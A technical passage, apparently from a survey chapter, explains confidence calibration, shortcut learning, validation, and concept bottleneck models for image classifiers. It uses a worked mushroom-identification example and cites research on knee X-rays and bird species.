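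Even a large improvement may not be enough for mushrooms. In the example, 15 wrong names remain among 700. If one in fifty of those errors were a poisonous species identified as an edible one, the risk would be about 0.04% per answer. That is still four times the 0.01% limit, which follows from a loss 10,000 times the benefit of the meal.

### When confidence can be trusted

Chow's rule requires probabilities, and a classifier's scores are probabilities only if the classifier is well calibrated. This means that when it gives a score of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores. If it is right only 70% of the time at a score of 90%, it is overconfident, and anyone who applied Chow's rule to its scores would accept answers they should reject.

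A classifier can work well for selective prediction but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. If it gave 99% confidence to every photograph it named correctly and 98% to every one it got wrong, it would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two would remove all its errors. A classifier that gave every photograph 90% and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Good overall calibration can also hide dangerous overconfidence on death caps if the classifier is underconfident on harmless species.

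Confidence is least reliable for species missing from the training data, which a classifier must still give a name from its list. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) measures this effect on three collections of plankton images. The classifiers named 96 to 98% of familiar kinds correctly. They also gave more than 90% confidence to 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of the images of unfamiliar kinds in the three collections, so a 90% threshold would have accepted those images.

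The mistakes also followed a pattern, with particular unknown kinds labeled as particular known ones. If a mushroom classifier behaves the same way, it might repeatedly identify a poisonous species missing from its list as the same edible one.

The problem is common in wildlife software. SpeciesNet was trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species, yet *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports that neither it nor its main rivals can identify a species outside their training data. Adding species to the list helps only partly. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) found that every model did worse when its list grew to 1,096 classes, because there were more similar species to confuse. Developers can also train a model to detect when something is unfamiliar, but they need unfamiliar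 examples to test how well it does this.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The main objection to relying on test scores is that a classifier can score well by using a shortcut, a pattern that goes with the right answer in the data but has little to do with what makes it right. If dermatologists usually lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, a classifier trained on their photographs could score well by detecting rulers. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, a classifier could likewise rely on the markings each hospital puts on its X-rays.

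A model may do well on an ordinary test by using the shortcut. Developers often shuffle a single collection of photographs and set some aside for testing, so the rulers appear in both parts. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) criticises this practice because real photographs keep changing after training. It divides its own collection of Danish fungi by date, using photographs up to the end of 2021 for training and later ones for validation and testing. This split tests for changes over time, but not for habits that stay the same, such as photographing a species in the same kind of grass every autumn.

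Blackman and Veerapen discuss a well-known case in which a model trained on patient records to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Their death rate was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have denied these patients the care that lowered their risk. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

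London replies that the model correctly answered the question it was trained on, which was who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question without a new test. This is correct, but such a test is difficult in practice. Testing the model at a second hospital would not expose the problem if that hospital also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. A trial that used the model to decide admissions would expose it, but people with asthma might die as a result. Reading the model before a trial harms nobody, and Cinà and colleagues recommend using explanations at that stage to discard implausible models. Ghassemi also accepts explanations as a tool for auditing a model, so the two sides disagree more about what users should rely on than about what developers should inspect.

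A strange pattern in a model is not always a fault, so finding faults by inspection is harder than the asthma case suggests. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated hospital patients who might have kidney disease, so that they knew the true causes. They trained a diagnostic model on 20,000 of these patients, and it performed adequately and was well calibrated on 100,000 new ones. An explanation method then showed that older age lowered the predicted risk, although the researchers had built the simulation so that age raised it. The simulation covered only people in hospital, where older patients were often admitted for reasons other than kidney disease, so the reversed pattern was accurate for that group. A doctor who rejected the model because of this pattern would have lost good predictions.

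### Testing elsewhere and watching afterwards

Defenders of tested accuracy answer the objection about shortcuts by pointing to external validation, which means testing a model on data from sites that supplied none of its training data. If rulers are common in one clinic's photographs and rare in another's, a classifier that depends on them will do worse at the second clinic. Few published studies of medical AI include such a test.

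Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many images taken in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. Critics use this case to argue that results from AI trials transfer less well than results from drug trials, since a change of hospital can worsen a model's performance. However, checkable steps would not have solved the lighting problem, and in the case as described the model mainly left images ungraded, which is less dangerous than giving confident wrong answers.

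External validation cannot reveal a shortcut that works at every test site. If dermatologists in every clinic put rulers beside suspicious moles, a classifier that relies on rulers will pass every test on clinic photographs but fail when a patient photographs her own mole at home without one. Testers need to use photographs taken the way the classifier's users will take them, and keep testing after release in case habits, cameras or diseases change.

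Monitoring works only if someone later learns the correct identification. Screening programmes learn about many of their missed cancers when women develop symptoms. A mushroom app's developer learns much less, because most people who eat a mushroom without harm never report it, and a lack of symptoms doesn't prove that the name was right. Someone who is poisoned may tell a hospital but not the developer.

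### Tasks that allow a trial

Mammography suits a large trial because breast cancer is fairly common and follow-up reveals many of the screening mistakes. Randomising was also ethical because both groups received screening that doctors had reason to think was good. Even so, the Swedish trial needed almost 106,000 women to yield roughly 775 cancers. For a cancer one tenth as common, an equally precise trial would need about a million participants.

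Researchers could randomise foragers to use either an app or a printed key. An expert would have to examine every basket before anyone cooks it, since a trial can't have people eat mushrooms on an app's advice. This would test the whole process, including bad photographs and ignored warnings, but it would need a great many baskets because deadly mistakes should be rare.

An easier test compares a classifier's answers with species labels that are almost certainly right. Picek and colleagues provide such a test set of 2,041 observations of 725 species, which they labelled with the help of DNA sequencing. They also record whether each species is poisonous, treating all inedible species as poisonous, so researchers can count dangerous errors separately from harmless ones.

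But 2,041 is a small number for this purpose. If a classifier makes no dangerous errors in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of such errors is below about 3/*n*. For 2,041 tests this bound is 0.15%, roughly 15 times the 0.01% limit, and the true bound would be higher because only specimens the classifier calls edible count. Showing that the classifier meets the limit would take about 30,000 specimens called edible, none of them poisonous.

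Adding a second check, such as a spore print, could make the testing much easier. About 300 error-free tests are enough to show that a risk is below 1%. If fewer than 1% of the mushrooms the classifier calls field mushrooms are death caps, and foragers misread fewer than 1% of death cap spore prints as brown, then a mushroom that passes both checks has about a 0.01% chance of being a death cap. This assumes that the two errors are independent, and it covers only the death cap. The spore print would not catch a poisonous species with brown spores, such as the yellow stainer.

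## Concept bottleneck models and how users correct them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a compromise between an identification key and an opaque classifier. Like a classifier, it learns from labelled examples and takes a photograph as input, but it first predicts a set of named features and then makes the identification from those predictions alone. A user who sees a wrong prediction can correct it, and the software then recalculates the identification.

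In 2009 researchers built systems that recognised faces and animals through lists of features, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to a label soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), with a simple method for turning such a network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Knab, Steinmann and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs in *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

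### Two models in a row

A concept is a human-named feature that the model has to predict, such as "volva" or "white spore print". The first part of a CBM, the concept encoder *g*, takes the photograph *x* and returns one number for each concept. For a yes-or-no feature, this number is usually a probability. The second part, the task predictor *f*, turns these numbers into a label, so the whole model computes

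*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)),

where *ŷ* is the predicted label. The predictor never receives the photograph. If the photograph consists of 150,528 numbers and the list has five concepts, everything the predictor learns about the mushroom has to fit into five numbers, which is why the design is called a bottleneck.

The encoder is normally a large neural network, and nobody can follow how it arrives at 0.1 for "volva". A CBM makes only the step from features to name readable. Most developers use a linear predictor for this step, according to Knab and colleagues. It multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a reader can see how much each feature counted.

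Developers can train a network to name the species directly from the pixels and to list features as a second output. Such a model looks like a CBM, but Koh and colleagues point out that editing its list does not change the species name. Editing the list in a CBM can change the name, because a CBM predicts the species from that list. The number a CBM assigns to a concept may still carry information that the concept's name does not describe, a problem known as leakage.

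The bottleneck also discards information. The poisonous yellow stainer matches the field mushroom on all five features in the table of three mushrooms, so a CBM limited to those features could not separate the two species, even if it identified every feature correctly, unless its concept values leaked other information about the image. Its developers would have to add a concept such as "turns bright yellow when scratched". Knab and colleagues call a list of concepts complete if it captures everything the task requires, and note that developers rarely know in advance which concepts they will need.

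### A correction worked through

Suppose a CBM estimates whether a mushroom is a deadly *Amanita*, such as a death cap, from three concepts. Its predictor uses these invented weights:

log-odds = −4 + 3 × volva + 4 × white print + 1 × ring

The log-odds *s* is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). A volva multiplies the odds by about 20 (*e*³), a white print by about 55, and a ring by about 2.7.

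The photograph shows the mushroom from above and slightly to one side. The encoder gives 0.8 for the ring, which is partly visible, and 0.1 for the volva, because grass covers the base of the stem. It gives 0.5 for the white print, since the picture contains almost no evidence either way. The forager then digs up the mushroom, finds a volva, and takes a spore print, which turns out white. She changes both values to 1:

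| | Encoder's value | Adds to log-odds | Value after correction | Adds to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −4 | | −4 |
| Volva | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| White print | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ring | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | −0.9 | | 3.8 |
| Probability of a deadly *Amanita* | | 29% | | 98% |

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value and recomputes the label. Here, correcting the volva alone would have raised the probability to 86%, and correcting the spore print produced the rest of the increase.

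A weighted sum can tolerate some user mistakes because one strong feature can outweigh a misreading of another. If the forager had overlooked the volva and entered 0, the white print would still have brought the probability to 69%. The same oversight in the single-access key led her to "field mushroom". In this respect, the sum is more like a multi-access key that allows for some error. But if she enters "no volva" and stops there, the probability falls to 23%, with no other feature to offset the mistake.

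When the probability of a deadly *Amanita* was 29%, an app that displayed only the likelier label would have shown "not a deadly *Amanita*", so the correction reverses the label the user sees. It should not change what she does, because 29% is already far above the 0.01% limit for eating the mushroom. This model can never meet that limit, since it gives a probability of 1.8% even with no volva, no white print and no ring. A CBM with these weights could warn a forager about a mushroom, but she would need much stronger evidence to treat one as safe.

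The value for an absent feature is also ambiguous. Knab and colleagues observe that many CBMs use a value near zero whether the model has weak evidence for the feature, has evidence against it, or cannot tell. A forager who sees "volva: 0.1" does not know whether the base is visible and has no sac, which is reassuring, or is outside the picture, which is a reason to dig. Confusing the two can be fatal.

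### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an existing network so that it has one number per concept, then add a training penalty when those numbers differ from the concepts' true values. The training photographs therefore need labels for concepts as well as species. After training, the model needs only the photograph.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from photographs, while the predictor learns to name species from the true concept values. Developers connect the two parts afterwards. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

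Σᵢ [ *L*ᵧ(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ) ].

The first sum runs over the training photographs and the second over the concepts. *L*ᵧ is the penalty for a wrong label on photograph *i*, whose true label is *y*ᵢ. *L*ⱼ is the penalty for a wrong value of concept *j*, whose true value is *c*ᵢⱼ. The weight *λ* sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. As *λ* approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary opaque network with a narrow layer, because training no longer makes the numbers in that layer match the concepts they are named after. As *λ* grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

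The choice between independent and sequential training affects how the predictor handles uncertain values. An independently trained predictor learns only from mushrooms whose print is labeled white or not white, so its training data never includes a value like 0.5. Putting the encoder's three values straight into the formula gave 29%. Averaging the formula's results over all eight combinations of features, weighted by the encoder's probability for each combination, gives 40% if the features are independent. A sequentially trained predictor learns from many intermediate values and can adapt its weights to them.

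### Arthritic knees and 200 birds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on two tasks, one of which was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The concepts were ten signs that radiologists use to assign these grades, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The researchers had started with 18 signs but dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The encoder had too few examples to learn these signs, and including them made the grades less accurate. In a safety-critical task, the most important sign may be a rare one, such as a volva in a collection of mostly edible mushrooms.

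The other task was to identify the species of bird in 11,788 photographs covering 200 species. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wing is black. Each feature in each photograph had been labelled by only one crowdworker, and workers sometimes disagreed, with some calling a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same features.

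To test interventions, they replaced predicted concept values with the true ones and measured how the labels changed. For the knees, they used a separate set of X-rays to find which corrections improved the grades most, then made corrections in that order. They measured root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades, with large misses counting extra. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced this error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

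In the bird identification task, the researchers corrected related features together, so one answer about wing colour settled whether the wing was black, red or any other colour. They picked the groups at random. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several corrections, since many of the features were probably irrelevant to identifying the bird.

A program, not a person, made these corrections by copying values from the datasets' own labels, which Koh and colleagues call an "oracle". The experiments therefore measure how correct values change the predicted label, not whether a user would notice a mistake or know the right value.

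The program that corrected the bird features also had an advantage that a user would not have. It copied values from data that gave every bird of a species the same features, so those values depended on the right answer. It would have "corrected" a dull young bird to the bright plumage typical of its species, although someone looking at the photograph would report dull feathers. Koh and colleagues skipped features that were not visible, but described the results as optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

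The knee labels are closer to real use, because they describe individual X-rays and most came from a single radiologist. Two radiologists assigned the grades, and a third settled certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with a CBM might do better than either alone, but say that more careful studies with people are needed to show this.

### Why true corrections sometimes made the grade worse

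In one jointly trained model for the knees, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues had set *λ* to 0.01 in this model, so errors in the concepts hardly counted during training. The predicted concept values matched the real features less well, and the predictor had learned to use those values rather than the true ones.

In the mushroom formula, a correction could go wrong if joint training led the encoder to give 0.6 for mushrooms with a volva and 0.4 for those without. The predictor could compensate with a weight of 15, so that the difference still added 3 to the log-odds. If the encoder then gave 0.4 for a mushroom with a volva, a user who corrected this to 1 would add 9 instead of 3. The correction would be true, but it would outweigh the other features because the predictor was never trained on a value of 1. A concept's value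 may also contain information beyond the concept itself. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the feature alone then cannot determine what the new value should be.

The independent model for grading knees was slightly less accurate than the others when users corrected nothing, but it was the most accurate once all ten concepts were right, because its predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. The best training method therefore depends partly on how often users will make corrections, and a developer who expects almost none has little reason to choose independent training.

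In the sequential and joint bird models, the predictor received raw scores instead of probabilities, and no particular raw score means "yes". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore entered a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. When they connected the predictor to probabilities instead, interventions worked better but the uncorrected model made more errors. They also found that corrections to the knee models helped less with a linear predictor than with a small neural network, and could not explain why. This is a drawback because a linear predictor is easier to read. It also means that developers cannot infer how well corrections will work from the accuracy of the labels and concepts, and have to test this separately.

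### Choosing the next question

Few users will check all 112 features. A multi-access key lets the user choose which features to check, but a CBM already estimates each one, so it can suggest which to check.

A simple rule is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares with random choice. This rule can waste the user's time on a concept that hardly affects the label. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) scores each concept by how uncertain the encoder is about it, how much knowing its value is expected to change the label's probability, and how much time or money it takes to check. The program asks about the concept with the best combined score, enters the answer, and recalculates the scores.

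*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a similar score that is easy to work out by hand. If the encoder gives a concept probability *q*, the score is

*q*(1 − *q*) × |*P*(label if present) − *P*(label if absent)| / cost.

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when *q* is 0.5 and falls to zero when the encoder is certain. For the mushroom, suppose that looking for a volva or a ring costs 1 and waiting for a spore print costs 5:

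| | *q* | Deadly if present | Deadly if absent | Score before cost | Cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volva | 0.1 | 86% | 23% | 0.056 | 1 | 0.056 |
| White print | 0.5 | 75% | 5% | 0.175 | 5 | 0.035 |
| Ring | 0.8 | 33% | 15% | 0.028 | 1 | 0.028 |

The print is the most informative feature, but the forager checks the volva first because she can do so immediately. Once she finds a volva, the print scores 0.026 and the ring 0.024, so she checks the print next. The procedure stops when the label's probability leaves the range in which the model gives no answer, when no remaining concept would change the label, or when the user has answered a set number of questions.

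This method depends on the encoder's probabilities reflecting how likely it is to be wrong. If it had given the volva a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the volva's score would have fallen to 0.006, and the question about it would have come last. Users are therefore least likely to be asked about the encoder's confident mistakes. Chauhan and colleagues adjusted their encoders' probabilities to match how often the features were present, which reduces this risk for images like those they used. For mushrooms, a developer could require the question about the volva every time.

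Chauhan and colleagues tested their method on the bird and knee datasets and a set of chest X-rays, and report gains of 5 to 10% over competing methods after five questions. For the chest X-rays, they took specialists' advice and scored each feature 1, 3 or 10 for how hard it is to check, since almost anyone can spot a medical device in the chest but some findings need a radiologist. An idealised method that used the right label to choose its questions did noticeably better, so the choice of questions could still be improved.

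For one photograph of a bird, a fixed list of questions began with bill shape and wing colour, which the encoder could mostly work out itself. Chauhan and colleagues' method instead asked about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. These are sensible questions, but a user with only the photograph couldn't answer them either. The simulated user's answers came from the labels for the species. The method therefore suits a forager holding the mushroom better than a friend who has only her photograph of it. Chauhan and colleagues did no experiments with people.

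In the original CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though a white spore print should make a volva more likely if the two often occur together in the training data. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that also estimates how concepts vary together, so that other values can shift after a correction. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes it easy to calculate which question is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label most. It also tests the models with questions in random order, which shows how well each model uses the answers when the questions aren't chosen to be informative.

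Knab and colleagues describe a model that stores users' earlier corrections and applies them to similar cases, so that users don't have to repeat them. This would help if the encoder kept mistaking a torn ring for a missing one, but it could also spread a user's mistake to later mushrooms. They conclude that tests of interventions with real users are "still scarce".

### Turning the predictor into a key

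A developer can replace the weighted sum with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. If the questions are about named features, the tree is a single-access key. The encoder predicts the answer to each couplet from the photograph, and the user can go through the same couplets with the specimen in hand.

The three-feature mushroom formula has eight combinations of yes and no, so a small tree could reproduce its answer to each one. With 112 features, the number of combinations has 34 digits, and a tree can only approximate the original predictor. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) round each concept to yes or no, then fit several shallow trees and add their outputs together. Each tree resembles a short identification key that contributes points towards a name. Replacing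 the linear predictor with these trees lowered accuracy on the birds from 79.8% to 75.9% before any corrections.

The trees also show which features to check, because the features that matter for a specimen lie along its path through the tree. Shen and colleagues rank these paths by how strongly they favour some species over others, and suggest checking the features on the highest-ranked paths. In their example, the encoder wrongly detects long legs, perhaps because the bird is near water, as many long-legged birds are. The program prompts the user to check two features, including the legs, and the correction leads to the right name. After simulated corrections to three small groups of features, the model with trees overtook the linear one.

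Rudin's objection to added explanations applies to such trees only if they imitate a predictor that still produces the name. If the trees replace the predictor, they explain that step faithfully because they produce the name themselves.

A single tree also reintroduces a weakness of single-access keys, because one misread feature can send the specimen down the wrong branch. Adding up the outputs of several trees reduces this risk, since the others may not use the misread feature, but it makes the reasoning longer and harder to follow.

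### Concepts without human labels

Koh and colleagues could use existing feature labels, but few photograph collections have them. Knab and colleagues ask separately which concepts the model should use and how it learns to detect them in an image.

Post-hoc CBMs start from an opaque network that is already trained. Developers look for patterns in its internal numbers that correspond to named features, then train a new predictor on those patterns. This saves them from building a network from scratch, but the old network may never have learned the features they want. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover bird features from an ordinary classifier, they got about 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% in a CBM.

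Label-free CBMs do not need people to label features. A developer asks a language model for the typical features of each species. A vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text, then scores how well each photograph fits each feature, and these scores replace the human labels. Other developers ask a vision-language model questions directly, such as whether the object in the picture is orange.

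Both methods make CBMs possible for many more tasks, but the concepts may match their names less well. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) notes that vision-language models make factual mistakes and describe things that are not there, so a CBM that learns from them tends to have less accurate concepts. The lists may also include features that no photograph could show. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) found that the bird concepts in earlier models included where a species breeds and what it eats. A list for mushrooms would almost certainly include spore colour, and a vision-language model would return a score for "white spore print" even if the picture showed only the top of a cap. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent CBMs bypass their concepts altogether.

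Debole and colleagues propose a compromise in which experts label the features in a small share of the images. Their method spreads these labels to other images that the vision-language model represents similarly, and it can select the most uncertain features for experts to label. With labels for as little as 1% of the data, its concepts were more accurate than those of CBMs that relied on a vision-language model alone. A local mushroom club might be able to record spore prints for a few hundred specimens, but not for tens of thousands. However good the labels are, the method can only learn features that leave some trace in a photograph.

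Some researchers name the concepts last instead of first. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with thousands of unnamed patterns that a program has found in a network's internal numbers. They build a small model by repeatedly adding the pattern that best explains where it still disagrees with an opaque "teacher" model. Another program then proposes names for the chosen patterns. The researchers recommend that a person check these names, which is feasible for a few dozen but not for thousands.

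The finished model uses its concepts one at a time and can stop once its confidence is high enough. Two concepts were enough for 90% confidence that one picture showed a gorilla, but 95% confidence about a polar bear took 14. On skin lesions, the only medical image task tested, the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%, far more than a doctor could check for each patient. Stammer and colleagues also warn that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the small model will reproduce it. A shortcut may be easier to spot on a short list of concepts, provided that the name describes what the concept responds to.

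### Captions as the bottleneck

Cagliyan and colleagues replace the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. A vision-language model, instructed to describe visible details such as colour, shape and markings, writes several captions for each photograph, usually five. A program deletes any species or group names so that the captions don't give away the answer. A separate text classifier then identifies the species from the captions alone and averages its scores across them. Nobody has to list features in advance, and a user can read everything the classifier received. However, the text classifier is a neural network, so the step from description to name is harder to follow than a weighted sum or a decision tree.

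A user can correct a caption by editing it. To simulate this, Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each of three datasets and added one phrase to every caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds and from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers. They call this human intervention, but a program chose the phrases. For each caption, it picked the phrase that counted most towards the correct species, whether or not the feature was visible in the photograph. The test shows that the classifier responds to edits, but the simulated user already knew the correct species, and the model still misidentified more than two-fifths of these birds.

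Free text may also give a forager less control than it seems to. She could add "white spore print" to a caption, but the classifier learned from descriptions of photographs, which would seldom mention a spore print. It might give the phrase little weight, or respond mainly to the word "white". In the CBM with three concepts, the spore print is a separate term in the formula, so before taking the print she can see from the term's weight how much the result will count.

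## Does naming features first cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, consider some loss of accuracy inevitable for CBMs, because developers can rarely list every feature a task requires. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Rudin argues that a good interpretable model probably exists and is worth looking for, while Debot and Marra describe what happens once a developer has settled on a list. The loss then depends on what the list leaves out and how strictly the model keeps to it.

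### Knees and birds in 2020

Koh and colleagues compared their CBMs with opaque networks on both of their tasks:

| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| CBM, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| CBM, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Opaque network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Opaque network that also lists features | 0.425 | 16.2% |

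On the knee data, the CBMs did at least as well as the opaque network. On the bird data, the joint CBM was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the opaque network, and the other two CBMs were more than 6 points less accurate. These figures are dated because the underlying image networks are from about 2015.

The network in the last row is arguably the fairer baseline, because it learned from the same feature labels as the CBMs, but its list of features had no influence on its answer. Compared with that network, the joint model's deficit on the birds grows to 3.7 points, and its advantage on the knees almost disappears. Much of the benefit on the knees therefore seems to come from the extra labels, which an opaque network can also use.

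The knee task suits a CBM because radiologists use the listed signs to assign the grade, so the features come close to defining the answer. The way the data were prepared also helped the CBM. The project that collected the X-rays had recorded most of the signs only for people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. As a result, the signs could not separate the two lowest of the original five grades in most X-rays, so Koh and colleagues merged those grades, and the comparison did not test that distinction.

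The 112 bird features do not define the 200 species. The original data had 312 features, and Koh and colleagues dropped any that fewer than ten species shared. Rare features are hard to learn because there are few examples of them, but a feature that only one species has is the best evidence for that species. The encoders got about 3% of the remaining features wrong, or three or four per photograph.

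A good list can also save training data. On the knees, a sequential CBM with a quarter of the data did about as well as the opaque network with all of it. Koh and colleagues analyse a simple linear case to show how this can happen. If there are *k* concepts and *d* input numbers, and σ²_C and σ²_Y are the amounts of random noise in the concepts and the label, then with plenty of training data

excess error of CBM / excess error of opaque model ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C).

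Excess error is the part of a model's error that a perfect model would avoid. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and a label four times as noisy as the concepts, the concept bottleneck model (CBM) has at most about a fifth of the opaque model's excess error. But the analysis assumes that the input affects the label only through the concepts, so it applies only when the list of concepts is complete.

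The ranking on the birds reversed when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. Each species had its own type of scene in training, but they shuffled the scenes for testing. The opaque network misnamed 62.7% of the birds and the joint CBM 48.2%, which is still too many to be safe. Each feature occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor guide to the feature. A mushroom classifier that relies on grass might fail in the same way as the opaque network. Koh and colleagues caution that the CBM's advantage depends on the list of features and on what changes between training and testing.

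### When the list leaves something out

The yellow stainer and the field mushroom share all five features in the earlier table, so no predictor can use those features to tell them apart. Suppose 95% of the mushrooms with this combination are field mushrooms and the rest are yellow stainers. The most accurate policy is to call them all field mushrooms, which is right 95% of the time and wrong about every yellow stainer. An opaque classifier could do better if the photograph shows a difference that these features don't capture.

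Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition for a complete list as

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0.

Here *Y* is the label, *X* the photograph and *C* the true values of the features. The expression measures how much information the photograph adds about the label once the features are known. He argues that feature lists are usually incomplete, partly because labels are expensive.

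An incomplete list can be dangerous if the app displays only the more likely name. If the app also showed a well-calibrated 5% chance of a yellow stainer, which is 500 times the 0.01% limit, the forager would leave the mushroom alone. She would lose a meal, and the app could never approve a field mushroom.

Even with a complete list of features, a predictor can fail if it is too simple. Suppose a species is poisonous if it has exactly one of two features, but harmless if it has both or neither. The two features determine whether a species is poisonous, yet no weighted sum of them can separate the poisonous species from the harmless ones. A key can separate them with three couplets, one for the first feature and one for the second feature on each branch. Debot and Marra found a similar problem in a task where models add two handwritten digits. Models with simple predictors could achieve high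 accuracy or rely only on the named digits, but not both. When the researchers gave one of these models rules taken from a decision tree, it did both almost perfectly.

The bird feature list is complete in principle, because the majority vote gives each of the 200 species its own combination of features. But the features recorded for an individual photograph are often not enough to identify the species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the features that a crowdworker had recorded for each of the same bird photographs. The best classifier named 37.5% of the birds correctly, while a joint CBM that received the photographs reached 72.6%.

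Saralajew and colleagues do not regard 37.5% as a ceiling, because the crowdworkers made mistakes, such as recording tail features when only the head was visible, and because a network can detect degrees of a feature that a yes-or-no label loses. But they also found that about 18% of the crowdworkers' entries disagreed with the species' official features, often because the bird's pose hid a feature or because males and females differ. A CBM that almost always predicts the official features must therefore infer some of them from other clues to the species.

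To see how much such clues matter, they made a model score each feature from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. It was 90.4% accurate on the features, compared with 95.8% for a model that could use the whole picture. But a simple classifier identified the species from those scores with only 43% accuracy, compared with 72% from the whole-picture model's scores. The two models also used different types of network, so the patch size may not account for the whole difference. Still, the small loss in the 2020 table probably understates how much accuracy a bird classifier would lose if it used only the named features.

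### What the remedies give up

Adding features that a user could check, such as the yellow stainer's colour change when scratched, doesn't always improve accuracy. The knee models became less accurate when Koh and colleagues included eight rare signs. A long list also gives the user more to check than she has time for. Tapli and colleagues used 4,751 concepts for a set of photographs with only 100 categories. ResNet-50, one of the image networks they tested, summarises a photograph in 2,048 numbers, so the "bottleneck" had more than twice as many values as its input.

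Concept embeddings keep the list short but attach more information to each feature. The model computes two lists of numbers from the photograph for every concept, *v*₁ for "present" and *v*₀ for "absent". If the concept has probability *c*, the predictor receives the mixture

*v* = *c* × *v*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *v*₀.

The user sees only *c*. If she changes "volva" from 0.1 to 1, the predictor receives *v*₁ in full. But *v*₁ might also contain information about the cap or the grass, and the screen would not show this.

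In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, concept embeddings raised accuracy on the birds from 72.6% to 76.9%. When the models were trained on the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 67.5%. Both comparisons are with an ordinary CBM built on ResNet-18, an old and small network, and neither includes an opaque model. The researchers then tried to recover the embedding models' answers by fitting a simple classifier to the displayed probabilities alone. Its accuracy was 69.7% and 52.2%, so about 7 and 15 points seem to depend on numbers the user never sees.

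A side channel sends extra information from the photograph directly to the predictor, bypassing the list of features. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 features. A CBM with independent training identified 47.6% correctly, and a model with 500 unnamed numbers beside the 22 features identified 73.3%. The baseline is again a CBM, so the 26-point difference shows how much a short list can reduce accuracy, but not how far either model falls short of an opaque one. He considers the extra information acceptable if users can still correct the named features.

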